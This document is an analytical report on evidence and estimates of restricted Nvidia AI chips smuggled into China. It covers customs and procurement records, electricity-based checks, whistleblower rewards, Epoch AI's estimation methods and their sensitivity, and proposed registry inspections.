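Researchers and reporters work from documents that companies and governments filed for other reasons, such as customs entries, public tenders and company registers, because they can't query a chip's location or demand a seller's invoices. These documents show that restricted chips reach China, and sometimes show the route. They are much less useful for working out how many chips arrive, and the published totals depend heavily on guesses about undetected smuggling.

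### What C4ADS found

The nonprofit C4ADS used all three kinds of record in a September 2026 study. It used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. It used corporate records to trace the possible Chinese ties of Megaspeed's owners.

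The 50 shipments average $268,000 each. Servers in the attempted Thai purchase of 2023 were priced at $227,000 each, so a typical shipment may have been a single server with eight chips. At that price, the 50 shipments would total about 59 servers, or roughly 470 chips.

To trace chips through trade data, an analyst searches shipment records for product names such as "H100" and then looks up who sent and received the goods. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the open-source investigators All Eyes on Wagner, reports six such shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. One trail led from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to Vietnam. A Vietnamese company then sent batches of 8 and 16 A100s to a company in Hong Kong. An electronics trade association links the Vietnamese sender to the website of a Chinese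 company. That is a good lead, but a customs entry only records what the exporter declared, and some shipments could have an innocent explanation, such as a return for repair.

Tenders give more detail about the buyer. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists four examples, but only one is an awarded contract for a named restricted AI chip. In that case, a state-owned research institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. The other two entries, for a facial recognition server and for networking equipment for a medical AI platform, don't name a restricted AI chip.

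A public record of A100s in China doesn't prove recent smuggling, because Nvidia could sell them there until October 2022 and a reseller might have kept some in stock. Records of H100s or Blackwell chips are stronger evidence, because exporting those to China has always required a license.

Larger searches have found more buyers. C4ADS reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents for a 2024 New York Times investigation and found buyers that were on the US Entity List for supporting China's military modernization. Costello (2026), writing for the corporate data firm WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Many of the records named Nvidia products and appeared on official military procurement channels. Costello concludes that the export controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the military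 from getting the chips.

### Why the records show so little

The 50 shipments are worth about half a percent of the $2.5 billion in servers that Super Micro sold to Company-1. C4ADS writes that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. Its procurement search covered only about six months, and C4ADS counted only chips named in a document. Buyers often include a few restricted chips in a large order for many products.

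Searching tenders also misses private technology companies, which are probably the largest customers, because they don't have to publish tenders as universities and army units do. Trade data are useful only if the exporter describes the goods honestly. Many sellers have told reporters that they mislabel shipments, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Company-1's servers allegedly left in unmarked boxes, and Bloomberg's sources place the company in Thailand, which is not one of the three transit countries in the C4ADS study. The shipments C4ADS found probably came mostly from small exporters who saw no need to hide anything from their local customs office.

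Trade records show legal imports much better than smuggled ones. Bloomberg could count 136,000 chips arriving at Megaspeed's sites because Megaspeed had no reason to disguise them. Outsiders can therefore learn more by comparing a company's imports with the chips it visibly operates than by looking for a record of a shipment to Shanghai.

Job advertisements have also provided a lead. According to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Megaspeed circulated an investor presentation in 2024 that described a very large computing cluster in an unnamed "specific area". Investigators then found a Chinese company with the same branding advertising jobs that involved work on restricted Nvidia chips near a Shanghai site. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and a job advertisement doesn't show where the chips came from.

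### Counting chips by their electricity

A company's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. All of Megaspeed's imports together would need roughly:

- 68,000 Blackwell chips × 1.8 kilowatts = 123 megawatts
- 68,000 older chips × 1.25 kilowatts = 85 megawatts
- Total = 208 megawatts, not counting cooling

The first line is based on 130 kilowatts per rack of 72 chips, and the second on about 10 kilowatts per server with eight H100s. Megaspeed's two publicly known leases provided about 86 megawatts, or 41% of the total.

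This comparison is weaker evidence of missing chips than it looks, because even the 86,000 chips in Nvidia's own count would need about 130 megawatts at the same mix of models, more than these sites could supply. Megaspeed must therefore have had other sites, a lot of chips in storage, or both. Nvidia's description of Megaspeed's sites also differs from Megaspeed's public account, so an outsider would first have to decide which buildings to include.

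Chips in boxes, like those at Sedenak Tech Park, use no electricity, so the power test can show that a company isn't running its chips, but not whether they are in a warehouse next door or in China.

The test is also too imprecise to catch small losses. The same 86 megawatts could run about 48,000 Blackwell chips or 69,000 H100s, so an analyst who doesn't know the exact mix wouldn't notice a few hundred missing servers.

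Meter readings are better evidence than leases because they show how much power the tenant uses. Grunewald and Fist list unusually low power use as a warning sign that a cloud company is diverting chips, along with few repair requests and few customers. If a tenant leases 100 megawatts but never draws more than 30, most of its chips are switched off or somewhere else. Peak use matters more than average use because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. Outsiders rarely see these readings, but a landlord could quickly give them to an investigator.

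### Tips and rewards

Some of the best evidence never appears in a public record. People who repack servers, manage warehouses or draw up leases can see chips being diverted. Singapore's case against the Aperia executives began with an anonymous tip.

Grunewald and Fist argue that the US government pays too little for such information. It already rewards some reports of sanctions violations, but they think these rewards are too weak to affect chip smuggling much. In April 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to reward people who report export violations, using money from the resulting penalties. The bill is modeled on a program at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalty. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each.

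The maximum fine is twice the value of the sale, so at those rates a tip about an illegal $10 million sale could earn $2 million to $6 million. That should be enough to tempt most warehouse managers. But the government has to collect the fine before it can pay the reward, and a front company in Bangkok may have few assets. Rewards would therefore work best for tips about server makers and distributors whose assets US courts can reach.

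Grunewald and Fist also want Congress to let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. About 70% of cases under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, began this way in fiscal 2022. Export cases would probably be harder to win because much of the evidence is abroad.

Most of the useful informants are also abroad. The SEC has received tips from at least 130 countries. Grunewald and Fist would open the reward program for export violations to foreigners, protect informants' identities and explore helping some get US visas. They suggest paying only for violations above $1 million so that minor reports don't overwhelm BIS. Someone would still have to separate real tips from rivals' accusations, and slow reviews have made other reward programs less effective.

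### Epoch AI's two methods

In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. Epoch estimates the number of individual chips at about 466,000. If that is right, C4ADS's records cover roughly one in a thousand smuggled chips.

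A smuggled chip has to leave legal channels and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total from each end.

For the first method, Epoch listed 12 alleged cases of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then made two corrections:

estimate = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all diverted computing power that has been discovered. Epoch assumed a median of 25%. It also applied a general discount for false or exaggerated reports and set separate ranges for the biggest cases. It assumed that China received 50% to 100% of Company-1's $2.5 billion in servers and 0% to 100% of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Its median estimate was 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

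Since 25% of 530,000 is about 130,000, the model in effect accepts a little under half of the alleged total and then multiplies it by four to cover undetected smuggling. Keeping the 130,000 fixed shows how much depends on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 217,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 |

Epoch's main text gives the 90% range for this rate as 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Either way, the evidence is thin. Epoch drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and argued that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than many illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier deals. This is reasonable, but tax authorities have far more staff and legal power than BIS has in Southeast Asia.

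It is also doubtful that a single detection rate applies to cases of every size, because a buyer of $2.5 billion in servers shows up in a server maker's accounts, while someone who moves 50 chips may never attract attention. If investigators have already found most of the very large schemes, multiplying the number of chips in those schemes by four makes the total much too high.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The range for sellers comes from Grunewald and Fist, who started from a Wall Street Journal count of about 70 and allowed for half or double that number. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller, which gives 117,000 chips. Epoch assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass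 through such sellers, and dividing by that share gives a total of 143,000. Epoch's full simulation gives 169,000 for 2024.

For 2025, Epoch widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers. It also allowed for much larger volumes from April to July, when US rules blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. The Financial Times had reported that smugglers sold over $1 billion worth of AI chips in those months, almost $400 million of it through one company. This method gives a median of 700,000 for the two years combined, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

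Epoch then averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion method. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to the other method's 700,000 than to the diversion method's 530,000. Epoch acknowledges that this is because both sets contain a few very large values, so averaging them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the list of sales inside China, so the methods share some evidence.

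### How the other estimates compare

Grunewald and Fist put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, used their figure as a starting point for a total covering 2024 and 2025. Epoch compares the medians:

| | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
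| H100-equivalents in 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents in total | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

The gap is wider in H100-equivalents than in number of chips because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved newer chips, with Blackwell chips making up about half of the 2025 total.

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch's second method uses the CNAS ranges for sellers and volumes. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

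Grunewald and Fist did check their figure against online advertisements. They found 57 listings in China for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

Listings in December 2024 advertised roughly 100,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and several middlemen may be advertising the same servers.

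An older simulation, which covers only diversion by cloud companies, has a median of 18,000 chips a year. It very likely comes from CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, which Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald published on October 24, 2023. Earlier that month, Grunewald and Aird estimated 14,000 chips for the same route in 2025. These simulations estimate how many chips smugglers could move with a concerted effort, so they are not evidence that anyone did.

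By 2025, Grunewald and Fist had raised their assumptions to between one and ten cloud companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. Multiplying the middle values gives roughly 65,000 chips a year. But they gave only about a 20% chance that smugglers were using this route on a large scale in 2024, so it added little to their median estimate of 140,000. The two largest alleged cases since then both involve companies that bought in bulk, so 20% now looks too low.

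### Did Epoch count the same chips twice?

Two cases account for nearly 90% of Epoch's 282,000 H100-equivalents, with about 141,000 from the Super Micro case and about 111,000 from the Megaspeed case. Epoch treated them as separate because Company-1 and Megaspeed appeared to be different companies with different suppliers. But Oreskovic reported that in December 2026 prosecutors alleged the Super Micro defendants had also diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers.

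If some chips are in both figures, the total is too high:

total = 282,000 − (share of Megaspeed's chips counted twice × 111,000)

| Share of Megaspeed's chips counted twice | Alleged total |
|---|---|
| None | 282,000 |
| A quarter | 254,000 |
| Half | 227,000 |
| All | 171,000 |

Full overlap would also lower the median of Epoch's first estimate from 530,000 to about 380,000, based on the midpoints of Epoch's ranges for the two cases. The lower figure is still well inside the estimate's range.

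Epoch probably counted few chips twice. A chip would be counted twice only if Company-1 bought it from Super Micro and Megaspeed imported it into Malaysia or Indonesia. Megaspeed reportedly bought mainly from Aivres, and a 2025 letter released by Senator Cotton's office also describes chips reaching Megaspeed through a subsidiary of Inspur. Super Micro had refused to deal with Megaspeed since February 2025. Company-1 and Megaspeed could have shared customers in China, and even a financier, without handling any of the same servers.

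The order that most directly links the two cases is also fairly small, at about 8,000 chips. If they were all B200s, they would be equivalent to 20,000 H100s, and subtracting them from the total would leave 262,000. But a Japanese company allegedly placed the order, so neither of Epoch's figures is likely to include the servers. If Super Micro filled the order and the servers reached China, the total should rise to about 300,000.

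The total depends more on whether the chips went to China than on the overlap. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips are still in Southeast Asia, the total falls to 171,000, the same as with full overlap. If the count for Company-1 is also limited to the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically said had gone to China, about a fifth of what it bought, the total falls to roughly 59,000. With a detection rate of 25%, the estimate would then be 236,000, below the bottom of Epoch's 90% range.

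That is probably too strict, because the indictment also alleges that most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants went to China. But it makes Epoch's statement that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 look overconfident. Much of the support for such a high total comes from the second method, which doesn't depend on either case but relies on guesses about sellers' volumes.

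The mix of chip models also adds some uncertainty. Epoch assumed that 80% of Megaspeed's missing chips were B200s. If only half were, which is about the same share as in Megaspeed's imports, the missing chips would be equivalent to about 88,000 H100s instead of 111,000.

### Measuring instead of guessing

Fist and Grunewald's 2023 paper proposed a way to replace the assumed detection rate with a measurement. BIS would keep a registry of exported chips, pick some at random and require the owners to produce them at short notice. The sampling formula for a single company's chips also works for the whole registry. If 10,000 chips had disappeared from a registry of a million, 229 inspections would give BIS a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Fist and Grunewald estimated that a full program would cost about $11 million a year.

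Inspectors could estimate the total itself from a larger sample. If smuggled chips are 3% of the world's AI computing power, as Epoch estimates, and inspectors could sample 1,000 chips from the whole stock in proportion to their computing power, about 30 would be missing. Inspectors could then estimate the smuggled share at roughly 2% to 4%, or 440,000 to 880,000 H100-equivalents, a range about a third as wide as Epoch's. Sellers would have to supply records going back to 2022, because a registry of new sales alone would leave out every chip in Epoch's estimate.
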